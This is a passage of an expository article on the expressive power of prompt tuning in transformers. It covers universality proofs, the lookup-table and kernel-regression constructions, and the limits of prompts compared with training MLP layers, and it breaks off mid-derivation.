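# Prompt tuning as a universal approximator, and its limits compared with training MLP layers

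## Soft prompts, frozen transformers and universal approximation

Prompt tuning adapts a trained neural network, usually a language model, to a new task without changing the network's weights. An engineer places a short sequence of vectors in front of the input and adjusts them by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, until the outputs suit the task. Because the model stays frozen, one copy can serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors. Li, Su and Collier report in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) that on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning comes within a couple of percentage points of retraining the whole model on most tasks in the SuperGLUE language benchmark. They add that the training converges with difficulty and depends heavily on the starting values.

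Prompt tuning leaves a model frozen and changes only the vectors placed in front of its input. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about what this can achieve in transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The first is that, for any chosen error, there is a transformer that prompts alone can bring within that error of every function in a very broad class. The second is that, for a one-layer transformer meeting a few technical conditions, there are pairs of training examples that no prompt can fit, however long, although training one ordinary part of the same layer fits both examples easily. The theorems are compatible, though they seem at first to clash, and explaining why takes some definitions.

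### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In a language model, the vectors come from the embedding, a lookup table that assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary. We write the sequence as a matrix $X$ with columns $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Each layer turns $X$ into another matrix of the same shape.

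Attention comes first. For each token $x$, the layer computes a score against every token in the sequence, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{Att}(x,X)=W_o\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,W_v x_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp\big((W_kx_j)^\top W_qx\big)}{\sum_{r=1}^{m}\exp\big((W_kx_r)^\top W_qx\big)}.$$

The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$, $W_v$ and $W_o$ (query, key, value and output) contain trained parameters, and the softmax function computes $a_j$. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The formula describes a single attention head; a layer with several heads adds up their outputs.

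A residual connection then adds the original token back, which gives $z=x+\mathrm{Att}(x,X)$, and the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes the result:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=z+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z+b_1)+b_2.$$

ReLU replaces every negative coordinate with zero. The number of rows in $W_1$ is the layer's width, or number of hidden neurons. Wang and colleagues use this version, which omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers include.

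The MLP layer applies the same small network to each token separately. A prompt adds columns to $X$, so it can affect the input tokens only by adding terms to the attention average. The theorems about what prompt tuning can and cannot do depend on how much influence these extra terms can have.

### Hard prompts, soft prompts, prefixes and LoRA

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, such as the instructions a person types to a chatbot. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ hard prompts of length $n$, which is a finite number. A soft prompt is a matrix $P$ of $n$ freely chosen vectors, most of which match no token. The model receives $[P,X]$ instead of $X$, with the same $P$ for every input in the task. Training adjusts $P$ to minimise the total error on the examples, counting only the outputs at the positions of $X$. Prefix tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang,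 2021), puts free parameters in front of the sequence at every layer, while a soft prompt has them only at the input layer.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) ranks these methods by expressive power. Every hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of its tokens' embeddings, but most soft prompts have no equivalent hard prompt because the set of token embeddings is finite. This extra freedom affects what a model can output. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model, each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without exhausting the possibilities.

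Every soft prompt likewise has an equivalent prefix, which consists of the vectors that the model computes at the prompt's positions in each layer. A prefix cannot in general be converted back into a soft prompt, because a soft prompt sets only the bottom vectors and the frozen layers determine the rest. The conversion from soft prompt to prefix relies on causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt's inner vectors are the same whatever input follows. With bidirectional attention, the input changes the prompt's vectors from the second layer onward, and a fixed prefix cannot in general reproduce that. Versions of prefix tuning also differ in what they learn. Petrov and colleagues learn a vector $s$ at each layer, which determines both the key $W_ks$ and the value $W_vs$. The key governs how much attention the prefix position receives, and the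 value governs what it contributes. Li and Liang learn keys and values directly, so the two can vary independently.

Li and Liang compared prefix tuning, which trains vectors at every layer, with tuning vectors at the input layer alone. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts. Prefix tuning scored 69.7 and retraining the entire model scored 68.2. Tuning only at the input layer scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, so a longer soft prompt stopped helping well below the prefix-tuning score. This gap reflects both what a soft prompt can express and what gradient descent manages to find, and the theorems concern only the first.

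Any behaviour that a hard prompt can produce in a causal model can also be produced by a soft prompt, and any behaviour that a soft prompt can produce can also be produced by a prefix. So if no prefix can produce some behaviour, no soft or hard prompt can either, but a proof that soft prompts are universal doesn't show that hard prompts are. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that hard prompts are not universal in one natural setting. For certain sets of questions, no transformer, however it is designed, can reach a low loss on every possible set of answers using only a hard prompt whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers.

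LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stands off the ladder because it changes what the weights do. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a trained $d\times k$ matrix $W_0$ frozen and add a product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. A square matrix of side 12,288, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two update to it has 49,152, and Hu and colleagues found ranks of one or two sufficient in their GPT-3 experiments. They trained only attention matrices and left the MLP layers frozen. When Wang and colleagues compare prompts with LoRA, they apply LoRA to the MLP layer, so their result does not transfer automatically to LoRA as its inventors used it.

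### Approximating a function and memorising a dataset

A sequence-to-sequence function $f$ maps a sequence of $m$ vectors to another sequence of $m$ vectors. Sorting a list of $m$ numbers is an example with $d=1$. Such a function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(X)-f(X')\|_p\le L\,\|X-X'\|_p$$

for all inputs $X$ and $X'$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a matrix by adding up the $p$-th powers of its entries' absolute values and taking the $p$-th root. A small change in the input then changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. Sorting passes this test with $L=1$. Rounding to the nearest whole number fails for every $L$, because it jumps. Wang and colleagues' universality theorem covers the functions that satisfy the condition for one value of $L$, fixed in advance, with all inputs and outputs between 0 and 1.

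To measure how far a transformer $g$ is from a target $f$, they integrate the error over all inputs:

$$d_p(g,f)=\left(\int\|g(X)-f(X)\|_p^p\,dX\right)^{1/p}.$$

This measure allows large errors on small regions of the input. Suppose two functions of one variable agree except for a triangular spike of height 1 on a base 0.002 wide. Their distance $d_1$ is only 0.001, but they differ by 1 at the tip of the spike. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, use a stricter definition of a universal approximator, which requires the error to stay below the chosen level at every input. Papers in this literature use "universal" for both standards, so a reader has to check which one a given theorem meets.

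Memorisation is a different criterion from approximation in $d_p$. A model memorises a dataset $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ when $g(X_i)=Y_i$ for every $i$, either exactly or within a stated error. Wang and colleagues require exact equality and check it at the last output token. The values of a function at finitely many points do not affect its integral, so a small $d_p$ guarantees nothing about two particular examples. This partly resolves the apparent contradiction between their theorems, although there is a deeper reason the theorems are compatible.

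### Universality when the weights are free

The model for all these results is a theorem about plain MLPs that George Cybenko proved in 1989 and Kurt Hornik extended in 1991. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$F(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}c_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error $\epsilon>0$, some width $N$ and some choice of weights bring $F$ within $\epsilon$ of the target everywhere in the region. With ReLU and a single input number it is easy to see why. The combination $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a+h)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-h)$ is a triangular bump of height $h$ centred on $a$ and zero beyond a distance $h$, and enough overlapping bumps, suitably scaled, trace any continuous curve. The theorem is one of existence. It gives no method for finding the weights and no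 useful estimate of $N$.

Width also lets a network memorise data. A hidden layer of $N$ neurons is enough to fit $N$ data points, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that a three-layer network needs only on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ hidden neurons for most datasets.

Transformers looked like a harder case because every token passes through the same MLP and attention compares tokens only in pairs. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli et al., 2019) showed that transformers can be universal approximators despite both restrictions if the weights are free. Its transformers have two attention heads of size one and four hidden neurons per MLP layer, whatever the sequence length or vector dimension, and only the number of layers grows. They can approximate, to within any $d_p$ error, every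 continuous function for which swapping two input tokens just swaps the two outputs. Adding positional encodings, which are trainable vectors added to the tokens according to their place in the sequence, extends the result to every continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a closed, bounded domain.

The proof divides the input space into small cubes of side $\delta$ and replaces the target with a function that is constant on each cube. A stack of attention layers then gives each token a number that depends on the entire sequence, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Yun and colleagues call this a contextual mapping. Once every token in every context has its own number, MLP layers can map each token's number to the required output. The contextual mapping alone takes $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers, or about ten billion for ten-dimensional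 vectors ($d=10$) and $\delta=0.1$. The construction is therefore impractical, and it shows only that the architecture can in principle approximate any continuous function.

The phrase "compared with an MLP" can refer to two different comparisons. In the classical one, the MLP is a family of networks that can fit any finite dataset given enough hidden neurons, and the question is whether prompts can do the same given enough length. The practical one starts with a single frozen transformer layer, and the question is whether an engineer gains more by putting vectors in front of it or by training the MLP layer already inside it. That MLP layer is limited too, because its width is fixed and it acts on each token only after attention. If two inputs leave attention as the same vector, they get the same output however long the layer is trained, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that attention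 keeps the training examples distinct.

### The order of quantifiers

Some hand-cranked music boxes read their tunes from a strip of punched paper. A craftsman can build one with 88 notes that plays any piano tune, given a suitable strip. That does not mean an existing box with fifteen notes can do the same. A longer strip would not help, because the box has no steel teeth for the missing notes.

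Let $g$ be a transformer, $f$ a target function and $P$ a prompt. Yun and colleagues prove that for every $f$ there is a $g$ that approximates it, so the weights may depend on the target. Wang and colleagues' universality theorem is more demanding because the same $g$ must work for every $f$, with only $P$ changing. This $g$ may depend on the Lipschitz constant, the sequence length and the permitted error, but not on the target. An engineer with a downloaded model faces a different problem, because $g$ is already fixed and wasn't designed for this purpose. A single target that no $P$ can reach is enough to show that prompting such a model is not universal, and the two-example datasets are such targets for one-layer transformers. This negative result does not apply to the transformer in the universality theorem, which has many layers and weights chosen in the proof.

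Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which one soft vector can specify any of the $V^V$ maps from a one-token question to a one-token answer, whereas a single hard token could specify at most $V$ of them. They then prove that prefixes face strict limits in a pretrained model. Yu and colleagues note that earlier universality proofs use specially designed transformers. Abbasi and Hooshmand blur the distinction between designed and pretrained transformers when they conclude that a pretrained model can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function through prompt or prefix tuning, because their theorem is about a transformer built for the proof.

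Sorting out the quantifiers removes the contradiction, but it remains open whether ordinary training produces weights that prompts can exploit so fully. The literature contains three positions on this question. The first is that prompts can express anything. Its newest version comes from *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026), which proves that soft prompts can bring even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights arbitrarily close to any function in a broad class that includes the Lipschitz functions. The second, held by Petrov and colleagues, is that prompts are structurally limited, because a prefix cannot change the relative attention that a head in a given model gives to the input tokens. The third appears in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues,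 2025), which argues that a prompt works like evidence that selects among the things pretraining taught the model, and that some tasks require changing the weights.

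## The proof that a prompt can select any function from a table stored in the weights

The proof that prompt tuning is universal uses a very large lookup table. A Lipschitz function changes little over a short distance, so a finite table of rounded values can approximate it to any chosen accuracy. At a given accuracy, there are only finitely many such tables. Wang and colleagues construct a transformer whose weights store the entries of all of them, and the prompt selects one.

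The exact statement fixes the number of input tokens $m$, their dimension $d$, the Lipschitz constant $L$, the norm exponent $p$ (any finite number from 1 upwards) and the error $\epsilon>0$. There then exist a transformer $g$ and a prompt length $n$ such that every $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ from $[0,1]^{d\times m}$ to itself has a prompt $P\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times n}$ with

$$d_p\big(g([P,\cdot])_{:,n:},\,f\big)\le\epsilon.$$

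The subscript discards the outputs at the prompt's positions. The layers of $g$ are as narrow as those in Yun and colleagues' construction, so $g$ gets its capacity from depth. Its attention is bidirectional, and it produces all $m$ output tokens in one pass.

### From functions to tables

We choose a spacing $\delta$ that divides 1 evenly, and round every coordinate of the input down to a multiple of $\delta$. The rounded inputs form a grid of $G=(1/\delta)^{dm}$ points. We round the outputs to the same grid. A function is now a table that assigns one of $G$ outputs to each of $G$ inputs, so there are $G^G$ such tables.

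The smallest useful case has one token with one coordinate and $\delta=1/4$. The grid points are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and there are $4^4=256$ tables. The function $x^2$ becomes the table (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5). The input 0.6 rounds down to 0.5, so the table gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.36. The average error over the whole interval is about 0.15.

Rounding moves each of the $dm$ input coordinates by at most $\delta$, so the value of an $L$-Lipschitz function changes by at most $L(dm)^{1/p}\delta$. Wang and colleagues pick $\delta$ small enough to keep this change below $\epsilon/2$. Their bound leaves out the rounding of the outputs, which can add another $(dm)^{1/p}\delta$. Using $L+1$ instead of $L$ when choosing $\delta$ fixes this, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

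### One prompt for each table

Wang and colleagues put the prompts on the same grid, so a prompt of $n$ tokens can take $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ values. There are enough prompts to go round if

$$\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{dn}\ge G^G,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge mG=m\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{dm}.$$

Four prompt tokens with four possible values each give $4^4 = 256$ different prompts, exactly enough for the 256 tables. An obvious way to number the tables is to use each table's four entries as the four tokens, so that the prompt for $x^2$ is (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5), but the proof works with any numbering.

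The number of tables grows quickly. Two tokens with two coordinates each, at the same spacing, give $4^4=256$ grid points and $256^{256}$ tables, or about $3\times10^{616}$. Each prompt token can now take 16 values, and $256^{256}=16^{512}$, so the prompt needs 512 tokens to select one table. It uses two prompt tokens per table entry because each entry is now a sequence of two tokens.

The proof next defines a single function $\bar g$ that takes a prompt and an input together, rounds both, and returns the entry for that input in that prompt's table. It returns zeros at the prompt's own positions. Because the choice of function is now part of the input, the same $g$ can be used for every $f$. This reduces the original task, reaching every function in a huge class by changing only the prompt, to approximating one fixed function of $n+m$ tokens. Yun and colleagues had already shown how to do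 that with a transformer whose weights can be chosen freely.

### Building the transformer

The construction first adds 0 to every coordinate of the first token, 1 to every coordinate of the second, and so on, so that each position has its own range of values. Next, $d(n+m)/\delta$ MLP layers round the coordinates. Then $(n+m)(1/\delta)^d+1$ attention layers apply the contextual mapping to the whole sequence, including the prompt. Finally, on the order of $(n+m)(1/\delta)^{d(n+m)}$ MLP layers turn each token's number into the required output.

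For the 256 tables, the sequence has five tokens (four for the prompt and one for the input). The transformer needs 20 rounding layers, 21 attention layers and about 5,120 output layers. Most of these layers handle the $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations of prompt and input, which are the four entries of each of the 256 tables. At more useful accuracies, the transformer becomes impractically large. An error of 0.1 for functions of one number with $L=1$ requires $\delta=0.05$, which means 20 prompt tokens, about $10^{26}$ tables and more than $10^{28}$ output layers.

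So far the transformer has used two parts that real ones lack: hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, and MLP activation functions that can jump. Multiplying the scores by a large constant brings softmax close to hardmax. With scores of 20 and 0, the second token gets only about two billionths of the weight. In the MLP layers, four ReLU neurons can replace a jump with a steep ramp. The outputs may still be badly wrong for inputs that fall on a ramp, but the ramps can be made narrow enough that these errors add little to $d_p$, which integrates over all inputs. A lemma from Yun and colleagues guarantees that a standard transformer can come within any chosen $d_p$ distance of the hardmax version.

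The lemma bounds the error over all prompts and inputs together, but the theorem requires a bound on the error over inputs under one particular prompt. The first bound doesn't imply the second, because a single prompt contributes nothing to an integral. Wang and colleagues write only that the error can be treated uniformly across prompts, but an averaging argument fills the gap. The hardmax transformer $\bar h$ gives the same outputs for all prompts in a small cube of volume $\delta^{dn}$. The lemma holds for any positive tolerance, so the overall error can be made at most $(\epsilon/2)\,\delta^{dn/p}$. Every such cube then contains at least one prompt whose error over inputs is at most $\epsilon/2$.

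For a function $f$ with table $\bar f$, take such a prompt $P$ from the cube that belongs to $\bar f$. Restricted to the input positions, the errors add up to

$$d_p\big(g([P,\cdot]),f\big)\le \underbrace{d_p\big(g([P,\cdot]),\bar h([P,\cdot])\big)}_{\le\,\epsilon/2}+\underbrace{d_p\big(\bar h([P,\cdot]),\bar f\big)}_{=\,0}+\underbrace{d_p(\bar f,f)}_{\le\,\epsilon/2}\le\epsilon.$$

Wang and colleagues extend the result to models that generate one token at a time. The prompt again selects the table, and each new token depends on the prompt, the input and the tokens already generated.

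### A single attention layer is enough

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tables but uses a smaller transformer to read them. (This is Jerry Hu's group, not the inventors of LoRA.) The transformer has one attention layer, with a single head of size one, and MLP layers on both sides of it, so all the contextual mapping has to happen in a single step.

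The proof adapts a method that Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato published in 2024. When the same token appears in two different sequences, attention has to produce a different number for it in each. The proof therefore uses a value matrix that reads tokens along the same direction as the key matrix, so the head returns, up to scale, the softmax-weighted average of the scores. If the shared token gives the tokens of one sequence scores of 10 and 6, that average is 9.928. With scores of 10 and 2 in the other sequence, it is 9.997. Provided the scores are far enough apart, different sets of tokens always give different averages. Each position has its own range of values, so the set of tokens also fixes their order.

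The differences can be extremely small. Hu and colleagues guarantee a gap that shrinks exponentially in the fourth power of the number of distinct tokens. Even for the 256 tables, where the five positions allow 20 distinct tokens, the guaranteed gap is below $10^{-50{,}000{,}000}$. No practical number format can represent a gap that small, though exact real numbers can. A better choice of weights might give a larger gap.

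The lemma in Hu and colleagues' paper allows attention matrices of any rank, where Kajitsuka and Sato needed rank one. Hu and colleagues present this as a step towards real models, but it is a limited one. For each rank, they choose particular matrices in which one rank-one term outweighs all the others, so the lemma does not apply to the matrices of an arbitrary trained model. Their universality theorems also use heads of size one, whose query, key and value matrices cannot have rank above one.

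After attention, every combination of prompt and input has its own number, which the MLP layers have to convert into an output. Hu and colleagues give two ways to do this. One uses on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{d(n+m)}$ MLP layers with four neurons each. The other uses just two MLP layers, one on each side of the attention layer, with a width of the same order. The layer after attention has a small group of neurons for each combination, which responds only to that combination's number, much like the triangular bumps in the classical theorem about MLPs. Their count of $3d(n+m)(1/\delta)^{d(n+m)}$ neurons comes to 15,360 for the 256 tables, compared with 20,480 in the 5,120 narrow layers, so using width instead of depth hardly changes the number of neurons needed to store the entries.

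### Does the prompt have to be so long?

Hu and colleagues state a condition on the prompt length. With $m$ for the number of input tokens and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant, as above (they write $L$ and $C$), it reads

$$n\ge m\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\left(\frac{2L(dm)^{1/p}}{\epsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

This is the earlier condition $n\ge m(1/\delta)^{dm}$ with the largest permitted $\delta$ substituted. They describe it as a lower bound on the number of prompt tokens needed to memorise any dataset, but their proof shows only that a prompt of length $m\lambda$ suffices for their construction. They count the tables, count the prompts on a grid of the same spacing, and make $n$ large enough for the prompts to outnumber the tables. This does not rule out a shorter prompt.

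A shorter prompt also works. The small case needs four prompt tokens only because each token is limited to four values. If the transformer is instead built on a grid of spacing 1/256 and ignores the extra precision in the input, a single prompt token can take 256 values, enough to pick any of the 256 tables. The same change works for every $d$, $m$ and $\epsilon$, so one prompt token is always enough for a suitably constructed transformer, if that token is precise enough. The number of functions a prompt can select among depends on both its length and its precision. Hu and colleagues nearly concede this in an appendix, where they write that an information-theoretic lower bound may exist and that they have not investigated it. Their claim about the number of narrow MLP layers a transformer "requires" has the same weakness, because the proof counts only the layers their construction uses.

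Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, use the condition to show how far such constructions are from practice. They take the vector size of BERT-base, a small language model ($d=768$), with two-token sequences, $L=1$, $p=2$ and $\epsilon=30$, and report that memorising two examples needs a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$. The condition gives

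$$\lambda=\left(\frac{2\sqrt{1536}}{30}\right)^{1536}\approx(2.613)^{1536}\approx10^{640.7},$$

and $m\lambda$ is therefore about $10^{641}$ tokens. The figure that Meyer and colleagues print fits $m^\lambda$, the sequence length raised to the power $\lambda$, which is about $10^{10^{640.15}}$. It does not fit the number of tables either, which is about $10^{10^{643.5}}$. The counting argument yields the product $m\lambda$, so the printed number is far too large. The corrected one is still absurd as a prompt length, and their point survives the correction.

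The choice of $\epsilon=30$ causes a separate problem. Meyer and colleagues chose it because it is about the largest norm of a BERT embedding, but the theorem restricts every output coordinate to between 0 and 1, so two outputs can be at most $\sqrt{1536}\approx39.2$ apart. A model that returns 0.5 in every coordinate for every input is never off by more than 19.6. It meets the target without a prompt, even though the supposed lower bound is $10^{641}$ tokens. An error of 1 would be a more meaningful target on this scale, and the condition then gives about $10^{2910}$ tokens.

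### Memorising a dataset

Hu and colleagues also use the construction to prove that prompt tuning can memorise datasets. They claim that, for examples generated by an $L$-Lipschitz function, there is a transformer with one attention layer and two MLP layers, and a prompt that brings its every output within $\epsilon$ of the target. Their result covers every output token, while Wang and colleagues considered only the last. It is consistent with the earlier proof that no prompt can fit certain two-example datasets, because Hu and colleagues attribute that failure to the proof's assumptions of full-rank attention matrices and a weak MLP layer.

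The proof has a gap. It relies on the error being small at each example, but the universality theorem only makes the integrated error small, and the spike of height 1 showed that the error at a single point can still be large. The construction can be adjusted to fix this. Large errors occur only for inputs on the steep ramps between grid cells. Because there are finitely many examples, one can shift the grid slightly and narrow the ramps until no example lands on any of them. The transformer then depends on the inputs in the dataset, which the theorem as worded allows because the dataset is fixed before the transformer is chosen.

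Hu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the data, which is true only in a loose sense. Any finite dataset without repeated inputs comes from a Lipschitz function for some $L$, but the required prompt length grows as $L^{dm}$. For functions of one number and an error of 0.5, the condition requires four prompt tokens when $L=1$. If two inputs lie 0.01 apart and have target outputs 0 and 1, then $L$ must be at least 100 and the condition requires 400 tokens. In higher dimensions, the same gap between inputs and outputs requires vastly more.

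### The cost of reading a long prompt

Attention compares every token with every other, so the time to process a prompt and an input with $n+m$ tokens in total grows with $(n+m)^2$. Hu and colleagues find that whether a faster approximation is possible depends on the size of the entries in the queries, keys and values. If these entries grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log(n+m)}$, and the token dimension grows no faster than $\log(n+m)$, an algorithm can compute attention to high accuracy in almost linear time. It replaces the exponential function in softmax with a low-degree polynomial, so the large matrix of attention weights becomes a product of thin matrices.

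For entries as large as a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log(n+m)}$, Hu and colleagues proved that no algorithm does substantially better than quadratic time, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis says that for the logic problem $k$-SAT with large $k$, no method is much faster than trying every possible assignment. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, explains that an OpenAI algorithm refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the hardness result is no longer supported. The almost-linear algorithm still stands because its proof doesn't use the hypothesis. The hardness result might also follow from a weaker assumption, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture is a natural candidate because it could still be true, but Hu and colleagues don't derive their result from one.

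The fast algorithm does not help with the universal transformer from the same paper. To tell sequences apart, that construction keeps the scores of any two tokens at least $4\ln(n+m)$ apart. With 512 prompt tokens and two input tokens, 514 scores must be spaced this far apart, so at least one exceeds 6,400 in absolute value. In a head of size one, a score is the product of one query entry and one key entry, so one of them must be at least 80 in absolute value. The fast algorithm requires entries well below $\sqrt{\ln 514}\approx2.5$.

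### The prompt as an index

In these constructions, the weights hold an answer for every combination of table and input, and the prompt selects the table. For two tokens with two coordinates each at $\delta=1/4$, the weights hold $256^{257}$ answers, or about $8\times10^{618}$. The numbering of the tables is arbitrary. Shuffling the prompts and rebuilding the final MLP layers to match would give an equally universal transformer in which the prompt for $x^2$ bears no resemblance to $x^2$. So the theorem shows that attention can keep every combination of prompt and input distinct. It gives no reason to think that a model trained on text has a prompt for every function, because nothing in ordinary training would fill its weights with such a table.

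The construction is also wasteful. A prompt of $m(1/\delta)^{dm}$ tokens is exactly long enough to write out the whole table, so a transformer that could find the right entry in its prompt and copy it to the output would not need to store any answers in its weights.

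## Prompts that turn an attention head into a function approximator

Softmax attention can look up answers written in the prompt because the weights in its average depend on the input. Suppose each prompt token carries a location $x_i$ and the value $f(x_i)$ of the target function there. If the head gives most of its weight to tokens located near the input $x$, it returns an average of nearby values of $f$. If $f$ is continuous, that average is close to $f(x)$.

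Statisticians have used such averages since 1964, when Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed them for estimating a curve from scattered data. With a Gaussian kernel, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i \exp\big(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i \exp\big(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\big)},$$

where $y_i$ is the value recorded at $x_i$ and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it an early precursor of attention.

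### Three prompt tokens for $x^2$

To approximate $f(x)=x^2$, a prompt can use tokens at 0, 0.5 and 1 that carry the values 0, 0.25 and 1, with bandwidth $h=0.25$. For the input 0.6, the three weights are 0.045, 0.734 and 0.221, and the output is 0.40. The true value is 0.36, and the four-entry lookup table gave 0.25. Narrowing the bandwidth to $h=0.1$ without adding tokens makes the approximation worse, because nearly all the weight goes to the token at 0.5 and the output drops to 0.25. Eleven tokens spaced 0.1 apart, with the same narrow bandwidth, give 0.37, so better accuracy requires both more tokens and a narrower bandwidth.

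Attention computes dot products, though, and the estimator needs distances. Expanding the square closes most of the gap:

$$-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}=-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2}+\frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2}-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The first term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. In the example this leaves the scores $16xx_i-8x_i^2$, which are 0, 2.8 and 1.6 for the input 0.6 and give exactly the weights above. Without the last term, the scores would be 0, 4.8 and 9.6, and the token at 1 would take 99% of the weight even though the token at 0.5 is closer to the input.

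If all the locations lie on a sphere, the last term is also the same for every token, and plain dot products are enough. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that when queries and keys have length one, softmax attention is exactly the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, with the scores divided by $h^2$. Transformers usually divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension. For a head of dimension 64 this means dividing by 8, so $h\approx2.8$, while two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. The largest weight is then at most 1.28 times the smallest, so the head weights all tokens almost equally. A prompt needs long vectors to get a sharp kernel from such a head.

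The estimator is also inaccurate at the edges of the input range. *Test-time regression* (2025) classes softmax attention with normalised queries and keys as a locally constant regressor, which fits a single constant to the values near each input. At the input 1, where all the other tokens lie to the left, the three-token prompt returns 0.91 instead of 1.

### One fixed head for every continuous function on a sphere

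Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, use this idea to prove a universality theorem. It covers continuous functions from the unit sphere of dimension $s\ge8$, which lies in $\mathbb{R}^{s+1}$, to $\mathbb{R}^{s+1}$. There is one attention head with fixed weights that can approximate every such function to within any chosen error, given a suitable prefix. This error bound holds at every input, which is a stricter standard than the integrated distance $d_p$. The sphere is a reasonable domain because layer normalisation places a transformer's internal vectors on one.

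Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, his doctoral thesis, writes out the weights. Each token has $3(s+1)$ coordinates in three equal blocks. The input $x$ fills the first block and leaves the others at zero. Prefix token $i$ is $(0,\ \lambda u_i,\ f(u_i))$, where $u_i$ is a point on the sphere and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The query and key matrices compare the input's first block with the prefix token's second, which gives the score $\lambda\,x\cdot u_i$, and the value matrix copies out the third block. Apart from the input's attention to itself, the head returns

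$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\lambda x\cdot u_i}f(u_i)}{\sum_i e^{\lambda x\cdot u_i}},$$

which is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with $h^2=1/\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ is part of the prefix, the same head can produce a kernel of any sharpness. The prefix is also readable in a way that an index into a table is not, because it consists of samples of the target.

The input also attends to itself, and the construction has to suppress this. Petrov gives the query-key matrix a block $MI$, with $M$ a large negative number, so that the input's score against itself is $M$. This works for one input token but fails when he applies the same head to several at once, because two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the score $M\,x\cdot x'$. If they point more than 90 degrees apart, this score is a large positive number, and the inputs outweigh the prefix. Setting $M=0$ repairs the proof. The inputs then score 0 against one another,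 while the nearest prefix token scores close to $\lambda$, which can be as large as necessary. A prefix cannot change the inputs' relative attention to one another, but that doesn't matter here because the inputs never need to attend to one another.

### How long the prefix has to be

Petrov and colleagues also give a Jackson-type bound, which says how much of some resource is enough for a given error. Here the resource is the number of prefix tokens $n$. Their proof first blurs $f$ with the kernel, choosing $\lambda$ large enough that the blurring costs at most half the permitted error $\epsilon$. It then cuts the sphere into $n$ small cells and replaces the blurred function, which is an integral, with a sum that has one token per cell. For functions of a fixed smoothness, this gives

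$$n=O\big(\epsilon^{-(10+14s+4s^2)}\big).$$

In the smallest case that the theorem covers, $s=8$, the exponent is 378. Halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, or about $6\times10^{113}$.

The true cost is far lower. Half of that exponent comes from one careless step, which replaces a good estimate of the number of cells with roughly its square. A more direct argument avoids most of the rest. Let $f$ change by at most $L$ times the angle between two inputs, and place the tokens so that every input has one within a small angle $r$. Compared with that nearest token, any token more than $2r$ away has a weight of at most

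$$e^{-\lambda(\cos r-\cos 2r)}\approx e^{-1.5\lambda r^2}.$$

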